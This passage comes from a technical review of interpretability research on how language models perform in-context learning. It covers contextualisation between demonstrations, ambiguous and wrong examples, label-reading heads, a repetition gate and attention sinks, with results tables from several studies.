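However, the parallel circuit might do badly partly because the other links carried misleading information. A label late in the prompt still attended to earlier positions, where it picked up information about random lowercase words. On a capitalising task, this gives the wrong idea of what the outputs look like, and a longer prompt contains more of it.

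Bakalova and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by removing links throughout training, so the models never learned to rely on them. They trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden vector $v$ with 20 entries, and the model must work out $y = v \cdot x$ for a new $x$ from 10 to 40 examples. With only the parallel links, the models did far better than a random baseline but worse than unrestricted models, especially when they had few layers. With links between the $y$ values added, they did nearly as well as the unrestricted models. Linear regression has little in common with naming capitals, but the experiment shows that contextualisation can be useful even when nothing misleading replaces it.

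### What the links between demonstrations carry

Bakalova and colleagues looked for the missing links by adding links to the parallel circuit one group at a time. On the capitalising task, only links from labels to later labels helped, raising the 2B model's accuracy from 55% to 97%. On the capitals task, links from inputs to later inputs raised it from 41% to 81%, and links from labels to later inputs raised it to 82%. They chose the links between inputs because these create fewer paths for information, which makes the circuit easier to interpret. The restored links are therefore one sufficient set, and the model may use others as well.

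They chose the links for each task using only the 2B model, where the resulting circuits kept at least 90% of the full model's accuracy with ten demonstrations. The same circuits kept more than 90% in the 9B model and 90% in the 27B model. These results are better evidence than the 2B result because the links were not chosen using the larger models.

They then changed the information passed through the restored links by using prompts that kept some properties of the earlier demonstrations and removed others. The links between labels mainly carried information about the type of output. When the model was naming capitals, accuracy fell significantly only if the earlier labels were no longer cities, and not if they were cities paired with the wrong countries.

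In the capitalisation task with three demonstrations, these links also carried some information about the task. The circuit normally scored 89%. It scored 81% when the links came from capitalised words that didn't match their inputs, and 56% when they came from words of the wrong type. Many of the additional errors were copies of the query or of another word in the prompt. With ten demonstrations, only the type of word affected the score.

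The links between inputs carried the type of input, and only the capitals task clearly depended on them. They might help with one of the paper's prompts, which includes Moldova, Georgia and Tanzania. Georgia could be the country or the American state, and Moldova just before it makes the country more likely. Replacing the earlier countries with other countries left accuracy about the same, so it doesn't matter which country came earlier.

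Earlier inputs affect the answer by changing how the model processes both the query and the later labels. With three demonstrations, the capitals circuit scored 79%. Accuracy fell to 58% when the final separator read a query state that reflected random earlier inputs, and to 70% when it read label states that reflected them.

Most of this exchange between demonstrations takes place in the lower half of the network, and the final position reads the labels mainly in the middle and upper layers. This order is consistent with the model contextualising the summaries before it combines them.

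Gao and Gao describe another signal that depends on more than one demonstration. Heads in early layers detect whether any label has appeared more than once. If every label is different, the heads that normally read the labels attend to the first token of the prompt instead, and the model favours none of the labels.

### Encoding texts better after more examples

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3 70B's representation of a sentence improves as more demonstrations come before it, as we would expect if earlier inputs help the model interpret later ones. Cho and colleagues measured this in sentence classification by comparing the states at the separator with vectors from a separate sentence encoder. The two matched more closely as they added demonstrations, even though the extra text could have made it harder to keep the current sentence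 apart from the others.

Earlier demonstrations helped most with unusual texts. Without demonstrations, representations at the separator were worse for texts whose words were harder for the model to predict. This correlation disappeared with eight demonstrations. Four demonstrations also improved accuracy most on queries whose words were hard for the model to predict.

Cho and colleagues conclude that demonstrations improve the encoding of each text in the early layers and provide more labelled examples for the query to match later on.

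However, the match may improve only because the model represents sentiment more strongly. After several labelled film reviews, a sentiment label is likely to follow the next colon, so the state at that colon may come to emphasise sentiment. Because the sentence encoder also tends to group reviews by sentiment, this would improve the match even if the model represented everything else about the review no better than before. The change would still help with the task, without giving the model a better understanding of the text.

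*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested whether additional examples recruit new attention heads or strengthen those already in use. The task used groups of three arbitrary words, with the third repeating either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). Mostly the same heads mattered with one example as with ten in Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, although their ranking was less stable in Qwen3. In Gemma-2, the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold.

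Wessel then patched the outputs of these heads from a ten-example prompt into a prompt with only the last of those examples. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17% to 88%, compared with 99% for the model with all ten examples. Some of the patched outputs were at the third word of the example, which has the same role as a label. The example was the same in both prompts, so those outputs could differ only because of the nine earlier examples.

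But most of the gain may have come from heads at the end of the prompt, which Wessel also patched. Those heads already had information from all ten examples, and patching just the last group of them gave 67%. Although the experiment shows that a single example leaves the circuit working but with too weak a signal, it doesn't measure how much of the missing signal was in the example's own summary.

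### When most examples fit the wrong rule

Ambiguous examples provide the clearest case for contextualisation. The pair "put" and "put" mentioned earlier fits both copying and the past tense, and only a pair such as "make" and "made" shows which task is meant.

Bakalova and colleagues put different numbers of ambiguous verbs at random places among ten demonstrations and measured Gemma-2 2B's accuracy, in per cent:

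| Ambiguous examples | Full model | Links of earlier separators cut | Parallel circuit plus neighbouring links | Parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| 3 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| 5 | 98 | 98 | 93 | 80 |
| 7 | 95 | 85 | 68 | 56 |

The full model's accuracy barely fell, even when seven of the ten examples were ambiguous. The parallel circuit's accuracy fell to 56%, and most of its errors were copies of the query. This would be expected if the final position simply combined ten separate summaries, seven of which were as consistent with copying as with forming the past tense.

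The model needed little or no content from the separators on ordinary prompts, but with seven ambiguous examples, cutting the separators' links lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%. To bring accuracy back to about 90%, Bakalova and colleagues had to restore links from the inputs and earlier labels to the separators, from each separator to its own label and the next separator, between inputs, and between labels.

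Contextualisation could resolve the ambiguity in two ways. Information from the clear examples could change how the ambiguous ones are represented, so that the state at "put" represents the past tense instead of copying. Or the representations of the clear examples could change in response to the ambiguous ones, so that the state at "made" has more influence.

To separate these hypotheses, Bakalova and colleagues patched the keys and values that the final separator read from the labels of either the seven ambiguous examples or the three clear ones. The replacement states came from prompts whose examples were all ambiguous or all clear, so they couldn't have been influenced by examples of the other kind. The circuit scored 90% before patching.

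| Labels patched | Source prompt | If ambiguous examples change | If clear examples change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ambiguous | All ambiguous | Large drop | Little change | 90 |
| Seven ambiguous | All clear | Little change | Little change | 94 |
| Three clear | All ambiguous | Partial drop | Large drop | 2 |
| Three clear | All clear | Little change | Large drop | 46 |

The results fit the second hypothesis. The ambiguous examples worked just as well when they had never been in a prompt with a clear one. They may still pick up some information about the past tense, but the answer doesn't depend on it. When the patch removed the clear examples, accuracy fell to 2%, so the ambiguous ones could not have held a usable copy of the rule.

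The 46% is the most surprising figure because the three patched labels came from a prompt where every example showed the past tense clearly, yet they did much worse than labels from the mixed prompt. Here, a good summary of a clear example is evidently not enough unless it also reflects the ambiguous examples around it.

### Why the clear examples count for more

The preference for clear examples that Wang and colleagues found is much stronger when the examples can attend to one another. In Gemma-2 2B, when only the third, sixth and ninth of ten examples had clear verbs, those three received 61% of the attention that the heads assembling task information gave to examples. When the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another, the share fell to 32%, barely more than the 30% that equal attention would give.

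On ordinary prompts, where every example is clear, attention during contextualisation stayed spread across the whole list rather than concentrating on particular examples in this way.

This would explain the 46%. In an all-clear prompt, nothing makes any one example stand out, so each example's key may not attract much attention. If three such keys go into a prompt with seven ambiguous examples, the ambiguous examples will probably get most of the attention, and the model will often copy.

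Wang and colleagues also tested whether attention is the part that matters, since contextualisation could instead improve the values that the heads copy. They summed the outputs of these heads into one vector and measured how well the model did the task when they added this vector to a prompt without demonstrations. Let $F(a,b)$ be that accuracy, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the normal run and 0 if they come from the run with isolated examples, and $b$ is the same for the values. The contribution of the queries and keys is

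$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

which averages the benefit of contextualised attention with the old values and with the new ones. The contribution of the values, $\phi_V$, has the same form, and the two add up to the total gain.

Across Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models, $\phi_{QK}$ was usually larger and more consistently positive than the effect of the values. Contextualising the values sometimes made the vector worse. The tasks included other kinds of ambiguity, such as translating "menu" into French, where the answer is also "menu", so the pattern isn't specific to English verbs.

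It is unclear how the model recognises a clear example. It may compare each label with the prediction it made at the separator, though neither study tests this. After several pairs like "put" and "put", the model should expect "make" to be followed by "make", so the label "made" would contradict its prediction. By attending from the label to the separator, the model could detect the mismatch, and the label's key could then mark the example as informative. In an all-clear prompt, the model would already expect "made", so there would be no mismatch. This would explain why the model needs its separators again on ambiguous prompts.

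### One wrong example among several correct ones

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies prompts in which one demonstration is wrong. In the main task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which and apply it to new numbers. The prompt might show 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13, but also 7 ? 2 = 5. The other task uses invented words for colours and objects, and one example gives the wrong colour.

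In tests on two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, each prompt contained four to eight demonstrations, one of which was wrong. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. It still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct, and the size of the drop depended on where in the prompt the wrong one was.

When the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer used the wrong example's operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Each problem has only two wrong operations, so a model picking between them at random would match the wrong example about half the time. Both models matched it more often than chance, but the raw percentages overstate the effect.

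To see what the models represented, Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect whether each operation appeared anywhere in the demonstrations, even once. With one wrong example in the prompt, the probes found both the correct and the wrong operation in the early and middle layers. Because the wrong operation did appear in the demonstrations, this result doesn't show that the model was considering it as the rule.

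Their other measurement is more relevant to that question. They changed the prompt to ask for the name of the operation, then converted the states in each layer directly into predictions. Neither operation had much probability until the late layers. In their tabulated results, the wrong example lowered the correct operation's probability at the end of the network from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong operation's from 0 to 0.22.

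They then looked for the attention heads responsible and identified two groups. What they call vulnerability heads attend strongly to a particular place in the list and change their output a lot when the example there is wrong. For a demonstration in place $p$, the score is

$$V_p = A_p \cdot \frac{\lVert o_{\text{wrong}} - o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

where $A_p$ is the head's average attention from the final separator to the tokens of that demonstration, and $o$ is its output at the separator. These heads are mostly in the early and middle layers. What they call susceptible heads are mostly in the late layers. Their direct contribution to the prediction shifts most from the correct operation towards the wrong one.

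Both scores are correlational, so Jiao and colleagues removed the five, eight or ten heads with the highest scores and tested the models again on prompts with a wrong example. The table gives the range of relative changes in accuracy on the operator task, in per cent.

| Model | Vulnerability heads removed | Susceptible heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6 to +8.5 | +8.2 to +10.3 | −4.7 to −0.9 |
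| Qwen3-4B | +0.9 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +1.9 | −4.2 to −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 to +11.1 | +0.9 to +4.3 | −4.4 to −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 to +4.6 | +1.3 to +2.0 | −4.9 to −0.9 |

The largest gains are 11.1% and 10.3%, but most are much smaller, and several are within about one standard error of zero, if the reported margins are standard errors. The changes are relative, so a 10% gain for a model with 60% accuracy would be 6 percentage points. But removing random heads consistently made the models worse, so the selected heads seem to contribute to the errors.

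The late heads may also be fairly general. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with 4 of the 20 most vulnerable heads. Removing the susceptible heads identified in the invented-word task improved accuracy on the operator task by an average of 3.8%.

These results are compatible with those from the ambiguous verbs, where the model did well despite seven unhelpful examples out of ten. The past tense rule fits all ten verb pairs, so the model can answer correctly without ignoring any of them. But no single operation fits every example in the arithmetic prompts, so the model has to discount one.

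In both cases, a few examples that differ from the rest strongly influence the answer. Three clear verbs outweigh seven ambiguous ones, and one wrong sum can outweigh several correct ones. If contextualisation directs attention to examples that contradict what the earlier ones suggested, it would help with the verbs but hurt with the sums.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is thin, however. Jiao and colleagues measured attention and head outputs at the final separator but never cut the links between demonstrations, so they can't tell whether the wrong example changes the summaries of the others or only adds a misleading summary of its own. Their models also reasoned in writing before answering, which could have weakened or strengthened the wrong example's effect. Isolating the demonstrations from one another, as Wang and colleagues did with the verbs, would test this directly. If the wrong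 example then did less damage, contextualisation would be part of the problem, and if it did more, the links would be helping to reduce its effect.

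## How the query finds and reads the stored summaries

To answer the film prompt, the model has to classify "I loved every minute" as favourable, find the labels that followed favourable texts, and copy one of them. An attention head can find and copy a label in one operation, because it copies most from the label whose key best matches its query vector.

This makes the reading step a lookup, with the query's class as the search term and the label as the result. Studies of text classification support this, but in tasks such as naming capitals, Bakalova and colleagues found no sign that the answer depends on which examples the heads attend to.

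### Only some heads favour the right labels

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* searched Llama 3 70B's attention patterns for this lookup. Cho and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if the final separator's total attention to the $k$ labels exceeded $5k/n_t$, five times what uniform attention over $n_t$ tokens would give. They counted it as a *correct* induction head if its attention to labels of the query's true class exceeded $5k/(|\mathbb{Y}|\,n_t)$, where $|\mathbb{Y}|$ is the number of classes.

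Most of the induction heads were in later layers than the heads that copy text into the labels, as a lookup requires. But more than half of the induction heads were not correct. Attention averaged over all heads favoured the right labels only slightly, although attention in the best heads clearly favoured them.

Cho and colleagues attribute this to how much other information the states contain. Two reviews can be alike in length, topic or wording, and each head compares only the properties that its matrices pick out. Some correct heads were the same across datasets, while others were specific to a task. Heads that compare the wrong properties copy labels more or less at random, which would push the model towards whichever label is most common in the prompt.

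The count may overstate how many heads are unselective. Four demonstrations, the usual number in these experiments, can't cover all six question types in TREC, so at least two labels are always missing. When the right label is missing, no head can attend to it.

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) gives causal evidence that in-context learning depends heavily on a few heads. With the labels foo and bar, intervening on 1% of the heads reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. When the model's prediction changed from foo to bar, these heads attended less to foo and more to bar. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50% accuracy, so the intervention must have done more than stop the model from telling the classes apart. It may have stopped the model from answering with either label.

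### The query's half of the match

The final arrow needs a representation of the query's class, but this doesn't have to look like the class information at the labels. Leaving out normalisation and position terms, the score that a head gives to label $j$ is

$$\ell_j=\frac{(W_Q h_q)\cdot(W_K r_j)}{\sqrt d}=\frac{h_q^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,r_j}{\sqrt d}$$

where $h_q$ is the state at the final arrow and $r_j$ is the state at the label. The matrices can map two different directions onto the same one, so "favourable" can have one direction at the arrow and another at foo.

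Gao and Gao found this in Qwen3-4B. They replaced the query with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 1.33 nats, and then patched parts of that run into the original run. The outputs of two heads at the final arrow, in layers 22 and 23, reproduced 0.53 nats (40%) of the change. Random pairs of heads from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05 nats.

The output of these two heads is almost perpendicular to the class direction at the label tokens, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07. But 64% of the output lies in the space of directions that later heads use to match classes, compared with 4% for a random space of the same size.

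To check that later heads use this signal for matching, Gao and Gao repeated the patch while keeping those heads' query vectors at their original values. Fixing the query vectors in layers 24 to 29 reduced the effect from 0.53 to 0.14 nats, and fixing them in layers 24 to 35 reduced it to 0.04. Almost all of the pair's effect therefore depends on changing what later heads attend to.

The two heads are specific to Qwen. In SmolLM3, no pair of heads reached 40%, and in Llama-3.2-3B the computation spans layers 10 to 27.

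### From the labels to the answer

Gao and Gao call the heads that do the matching "readers". Qwen3-4B has about ninety of them, all in the upper layers, and each attends more to labels whose class matches the query's. Copier heads in the last six layers then turn some of the information the readers collect into a prediction.

To measure how much passes through the readers, Gao and Gao changed the class of one demonstration's sentence and patched only the outputs of twenty readers at the final arrow. This reproduced about 60% of the change in margin in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3, and about half in Llama.

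They then held the inputs to the late attention heads fixed, followed by the inputs to the late MLPs. The reductions show roughly where the readers' output goes:

| Route from the readers to the answer | Qwen3-4B, rare words | Qwen3-4B, symbols | SmolLM3, rare words | SmolLM3, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through late attention heads | 25% | 35% | 36% | 18% |
| Through late MLPs | 39% | 30% | 27% | 47% |
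| Directly to the output | 36% | 35% | 37% | 35% |

The rare-word labels include quil and zorp, and the symbol labels include foo and bar. In both models, the copiers are only one of three routes. In Llama, holding the late layers' inputs fixed didn't reduce the effect, so the readers there seem to work without copiers.

A different measure makes the copiers look much more important. The output scores are a sum of what each component writes, so Gao and Gao could divide Qwen's margin of 0.68 nats on prompts with twelve demonstrations among the components. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats, while attention in layers 21 to 29, where the readers are, contributed only 0.14. Other components, including the late MLPs, made up the difference. This method attributes the contribution to whichever component writes to the output last, even if that component only passes on information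 from an earlier head.

### A formula for attention to matching labels

Because a reader's attention weights come from a softmax, a short formula gives the share that goes to matching labels. Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, and $n_m$ of them follow texts of the query's class. Measure all scores relative to the non-matching labels, so that each of those has a score of 0 and adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator. Let $L$ be the score of a matching label and $L_{\text{sink}}$ the score of the first token, and let all the other tokens together add $n_{\text{rest}}$. Then

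$$m=\frac{n_m e^{L}}{e^{L_{\text{sink}}}+n_{\text{rest}}+(N-n_m)+n_m e^{L}}$$

Suppose $L=3$, $N=12$ and $n_{\text{rest}}+e^{L_{\text{sink}}}=60$. Six matching labels add $6\times 20.1=120.5$ to the denominator, so their combined share is $120.5/(120.5+6+60)=0.65$. Two matching labels get $40.2/(40.2+10+60)=0.36$. The combined share is higher with six matches than with two, but each matching label gets less, 0.11 instead of 0.18.

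The formula is only algebra. Gao and Gao tested whether each head's constants stay the same when the prompt changes. They fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations, divided evenly among two, three, four or six classes, then used them to predict attention in other prompts.

| Prompts | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve demonstrations (used for fitting) | 127 of 140 heads within 0.1 | 124 of 125 heads within 0.1 |
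| One label per class (predicted) | median error 0.07 | median error 0.04 |
| Eighteen demonstrations (predicted) | median error 0.15 | median error 0.13 |

The good fit at twelve demonstrations is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of these heads put only a few hundredths of their attention on matching labels, so a prediction within 0.1 of the true value could still be off by more than the value itself. The fairly accurate predictions for one label per class are a better test.

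The formula fails at eighteen demonstrations, where it predicts too much attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads. With the illustrative constants, it predicts that this attention rises from 0.65 with six matches out of twelve to 0.72 with nine out of eighteen. In real heads, it hardly changes. One reader head in layer 29 put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine, so adding matching labels mostly divided the same amount of attention among more of them.

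A longer prompt also has more ordinary tokens, which should raise $n_{\text{rest}}$ and account for some of the error. But that can't explain the attention to the first token, which stayed at 34% to 36% for the sharpest readers in Qwen at both prompt lengths, however many labels matched. According to the formula, this share should fall as matching labels are added, even at the same prompt length. Gao and Gao describe these fixed shares but have no explanation for them.

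### When no label repeats

With two demonstrations per class, Qwen3-4B retrieves the right label 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% with one and 96% with six. Gao and Gao found that repeating labels is important in itself, apart from any other benefits of more examples. Even a label that appears only once can be retrieved, as long as other labels in the prompt repeat.

To isolate the effect, they wrote pairs of prompts with four demonstrations each. In one version, two sentences about food have the label foo and two favourable reviews have the label bar. In the other, new words replace the last two labels so that no label repeats, and everything else stays the same.

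The state at the final arrow differs between the two versions along a direction $g$. Gao and Gao tested $g$ on pairs of prompts they had not used to find it, and it separated every pair. The signal begins with sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 that attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then collect the result from the labels and write it at the final arrow.

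Gao and Gao call $g$ a gate because it affects whether the readers attend to the labels. When $g$ signals a repeat, the first token's score falls and attention shifts from that token to the labels.

A small change in the first token's score can greatly change how much attention the matching label gets. Suppose one label out of four matches, $L=3$, the ordinary tokens add 10 to the denominator, and the first token adds 200. The matching label then gets $20.1/(20.1+3+10+200)=0.09$ of the attention, and the first token gets 0.86. If the first token's score drops by 3.65, it adds only 5.2 to the denominator, and the matching label's share rises to 0.52.

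Gao and Gao added $g$ to prompts without repeated labels and measured the effect on three strong readers. The first token's score fell relative to the matching label's in all three, by 1.75, 3.25 and the 3.65 given above. Adding random directions changed the difference between these scores by at most 0.2. Adding $g$ also widened the gap between matching and non-matching labels, but only by 0.34 to 0.48, so $g$ mainly controls how much the readers read rather than which labels they read.

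Whether $g$ changes the answer by this route is less certain. Gao and Gao removed the sixteen early heads and added $g$ to prompts without repeats, which raised the margin by 0.58 nats, or 0.90 at twice the strength. When they then removed $g$ only from the query vectors of twenty readers, the gains fell to 0.43 and 0.61 nats. So only about a quarter to a third of the effect passed through those readers' queries, and they could not trace the rest.

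The paired prompts also differ in more than repetition. In the version without repeats, two sentences about food have different labels, which is evidence that the class doesn't determine the label. The direction $g$ might therefore partly represent whether the labels follow a consistent rule. The involvement of early heads that detect copies supports the simpler explanation that $g$ represents repetition, but removing those heads closed only about half of the gap between the two versions. In a later experiment on new prompts with repeated labels, removing the same heads reduced the signal from 18 to 13, compared with a drop from 18 to about zero in the original experiment.

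### Attention with nowhere useful to go

Gao and Gao use the term "null action" for reading heads falling back on the first token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) explains why a head might need this fallback. For a task in which a head must act only if a trigger appears, it proves that softmax attention needs a sink to do nothing when the trigger is absent. A model with ReLU attention can do the same task without a sink because its attention weights don't have to sum to one.

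A head that puts all its attention on the sink adds nothing to the residual stream only if the sink's value is zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a single attention head to suppress its output under certain conditions, and the head learned a sink with a value close to zero.

Qwen3-4B doesn't add a special token at the start, so the sink holds the first word of the prompt. Setting the sink's value to zero in the readers' layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeated labels and by only 0.03 on prompts with them. Replacing it with the value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. The null action therefore adds something to the final state, although Gao and Gao don't identify what.

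### The gate in other models

Adding $g$ also raised the margin in SmolLM3 and Llama-3.2-3B, by 0.53 and 0.64 nats. Removing it from the readers' queries cancelled 12% to 46% of the gain in SmolLM3 and 37% to 79% in Llama. But Gao and Gao could show only in Qwen that the early copy-detecting heads affect the answer through the gate. Removing these heads in SmolLM3 raised the margin by 0.90 nats, perhaps because they carry other information too.

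Llama's gate is also weaker. Llama still answered with a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the Llama heads that score highest on a standard test for induction heads raised the margin by about 1 nat, so these heads seem to keep the readers' attention on the first token.

The gate has an effect in Qwen3 models of every size tested. Removing $g$ from prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin by 1.35 nats in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 0.69 to 1.07 nats in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The effect doesn't grow steadily with size, so the gate doesn't explain why larger models are better at following unusual labels.

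To find out why a model would develop a gate, Gao and Gao trained four-layer transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Each invented word belonged to two of eight hidden classes, the three words in each sentence had exactly one class in common, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt. The models learned to store classes at the labels and read them at the query. But they developed no gate, whether they trained only on prompts with repeated labels or on a mixture of prompts with and without them. Their margins were between 8.8 and 10.7 nats for both kinds of prompt.

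In these training sets, reading the labels always gave the right answer, so a gate would have been useless. Gao and Gao then changed the prompts without repeats so that the right answer was a random label absent from the demonstrations, which made reading the labels a mistake on those prompts. Four of five models learned the task, and all four answered prompts with repeats more confidently, with margins of about 9 nats compared with about 2.

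That difference alone isn't surprising, because the training rewarded it. Steering is a better test of whether a separate signal controls the reading:

| Model | Repeated labels, pushed towards "no repeats" | Random push | No repeats, pushed towards "repeated" | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Seed 1 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Seed 2 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
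| Seed 4 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

The numbers are margins in nats after the push. The signal could switch reading off in two models and on in two, but only seed 1 responded strongly in both directions. The same pushes had almost no effect in the models without a gate. This shows that penalising unnecessary reading can produce a gate. Ordinary text probably has a similar effect on large models, since most of it contains no demonstrations, but these experiments don't test that.

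### Choosing a class or applying one function

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2 2B needs to find demonstrations similar to the query. They replaced the query vectors that the final separator used to attend to the labels with query vectors from other prompts for the same task. For example, a prompt asking for the capital of France might use the query vectors from one asking about Japan. If the model needed to match demonstrations to the query, accuracy should have fallen. With ten demonstrations, it changed by no more than 2 percentage points on any of the five tasks. Replacing the keys also made little difference, as described earlier.

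The paper concludes that these heads don't favour examples that resemble the query, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it measured accuracy, not attention. When the query is France, the heads might well attend more to examples with neighbouring countries without affecting the answer.

The formula for attention shows how much this can matter. Let $m$ be the attention to labels that match the query and $m'$ the attention to those that don't. In the film prompt, what a head contributes to the right answer depends on the difference between the two. In the capitals prompt, where any label can supply the relation, it depends on the total:

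$$\text{choice between classes} \propto m-m', \qquad \text{one function for all inputs} \propto m+m'$$

With the illustrative constants and six labels of each class, $m$ is 0.65 and $m'$ is 0.03. If the query vectors are taken from a prompt with the opposite class, the two values swap. Their difference changes from +0.61 to −0.61, which reverses the answer, but their total stays at 0.68. The heads could therefore work in the same way in both studies, even though Gao and Gao found a large effect of matching in classification and Bakalova and colleagues found none in their five tasks.

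Adding a fixed number is another task with one function for all inputs. If the examples turn 3 into 8 and 10 into 15, each one alone shows that the rule is to add 5, whatever the query is. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) traces Llama-3-8B's ability to do this task to just three attention heads. This fits the idea that the model can combine the examples without choosing among them, although the study didn't test matching.

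The kind of task is a good explanation for the disagreement, and Bakalova and colleagues also suggest that classification may use a different circuit from tasks with more varied inputs. But the studies also used different models, and none ran both tests in the same model. Replacing the film prompt's query vectors in Gemma-2, first with those from a prompt of the same class and then with those from a prompt of the opposite class, would show whether the task or the model explains the disagreement.

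### Heads that read the labels without choosing one

Even within classification, the heads that read the labels may not be the ones that choose between them. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, argue that some heads recognise the set of possible labels and others pick the right one. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B on seven datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt.

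They scored each head by what it writes at the final position. If $a$ is the head's output and $P$ projects it onto the space of directions that raise or lower the labels' output scores, the recognition score is $\lVert Pa\rVert$. The score for picking the right label is

$$\frac{\text{mean over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } \; a\cdot(w_{y^*}-w_{y'})}{\lVert Pa\rVert}$$

where $w_{y^*}$ is the output direction of the right label and $w_{y'}$ that of a wrong one.

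Removing the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the 3% that scored highest for picking the right label lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, while the heads for picking the right label attended mostly to the query's text.

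This seems to conflict with a lookup, in which the heads that attend to the labels also choose between them. But heads that attend to the labels could contribute most of the choice and still have low second scores, because the second score divides by the size of the head's output among the labels. With two labels, it therefore depends only on the direction of that output, so a head that writes a tiny amount in exactly the right direction ranks above one that writes a lot in roughly the right direction.

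Some of the heads that attend to the query may also identify its class, as Gao and Gao's two query heads do. Without them, the readers would still find the labels but would select the right one less reliably. This would lower accuracy but leave most answers valid, as Yang and colleagues found. It is only a partial explanation, because their scores select heads that write towards the right label themselves.

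A model can often pick "positive" from the query alone because the label has an ordinary meaning. Yang and colleagues replaced such labels with arbitrary ones, such as 0 and 1, and found that removing the heads that pick the right label still hurt performance about as much as it did with the original labels. Those heads therefore do more than match a review's sentiment to a word with a similar meaning.

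### Why no single head is necessary

Removing twenty reader heads from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on new prompts, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Yet removing any single reader head lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. The single head whose removal lowered it most, by 0.14 nats, was one of the two query heads.

Gao and Gao attribute this to the size of each head's output. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads ($1.3/0.2=6.5$). In practice, when they changed the query's class, 14 heads accounted for half of the change in the answer and 46 for 80%.

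This arithmetic explains why many heads have to write the answer, but not why so many have to read the labels. In Qwen, about two thirds of what the label-reading heads contribute passes through later heads and MLPs, and a limit on direct contributions doesn't apply to that part. Also, 0.2 is the most that any head wrote, and a head may be able to write more.

Gao and Gao tested whether output size was the only problem by amplifying three of the readers. Doubling their output raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels. Removing the other seventeen readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the remaining three readers' output by four then recovered only about half of that loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The other readers evidently supply something that these three lack. They might, for example, detect different aspects of the class or read different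 labels.

### Keeping only the named heads

Removing heads shows that they contribute to the answer, but not that they are enough to produce it. Gao and Gao tested the second point by keeping a set of named heads at the final arrow and replacing the outputs of all the others there with outputs from a similar prompt. These are the margins in Qwen3-4B, in nats:

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Symbols | Rare words |
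|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads include the readers, copiers and query heads, along with others that work against recently seen labels. Gao and Gao summarise the result by saying that these heads keep about 60% of the margin, but the table gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. With average outputs as replacements, the figures are 60% and 77%. Either way, these heads do far better than random ones.

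The larger set more than doubles the intact model's margin. Gao and Gao take this as evidence that the circuit is complete, since no necessary part seems to be missing from the upper layers. But the set doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour accurately, because the intact model gives the right answer with much less confidence. The heads left out of the set must, on balance, reduce the margin, so a full account of how the model answers would have to include them.

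All these figures measure only how the query reads the stored summaries. The model ran normally at every other position, so the label tokens already held their usual contents. The results would be the same even if the list of named heads left out the ones that carry information from the text to the labels.

The choice of replacement also has a large effect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that, for an earlier circuit, replacing outputs with those from other prompts gave systematically lower scores than replacing them with averages. The same is true here. When Gao and Gao averaged over ordinary text instead of similar prompts, the named heads did no better than random ones, because the replacements left the final state unlike anything the late layers normally receive.

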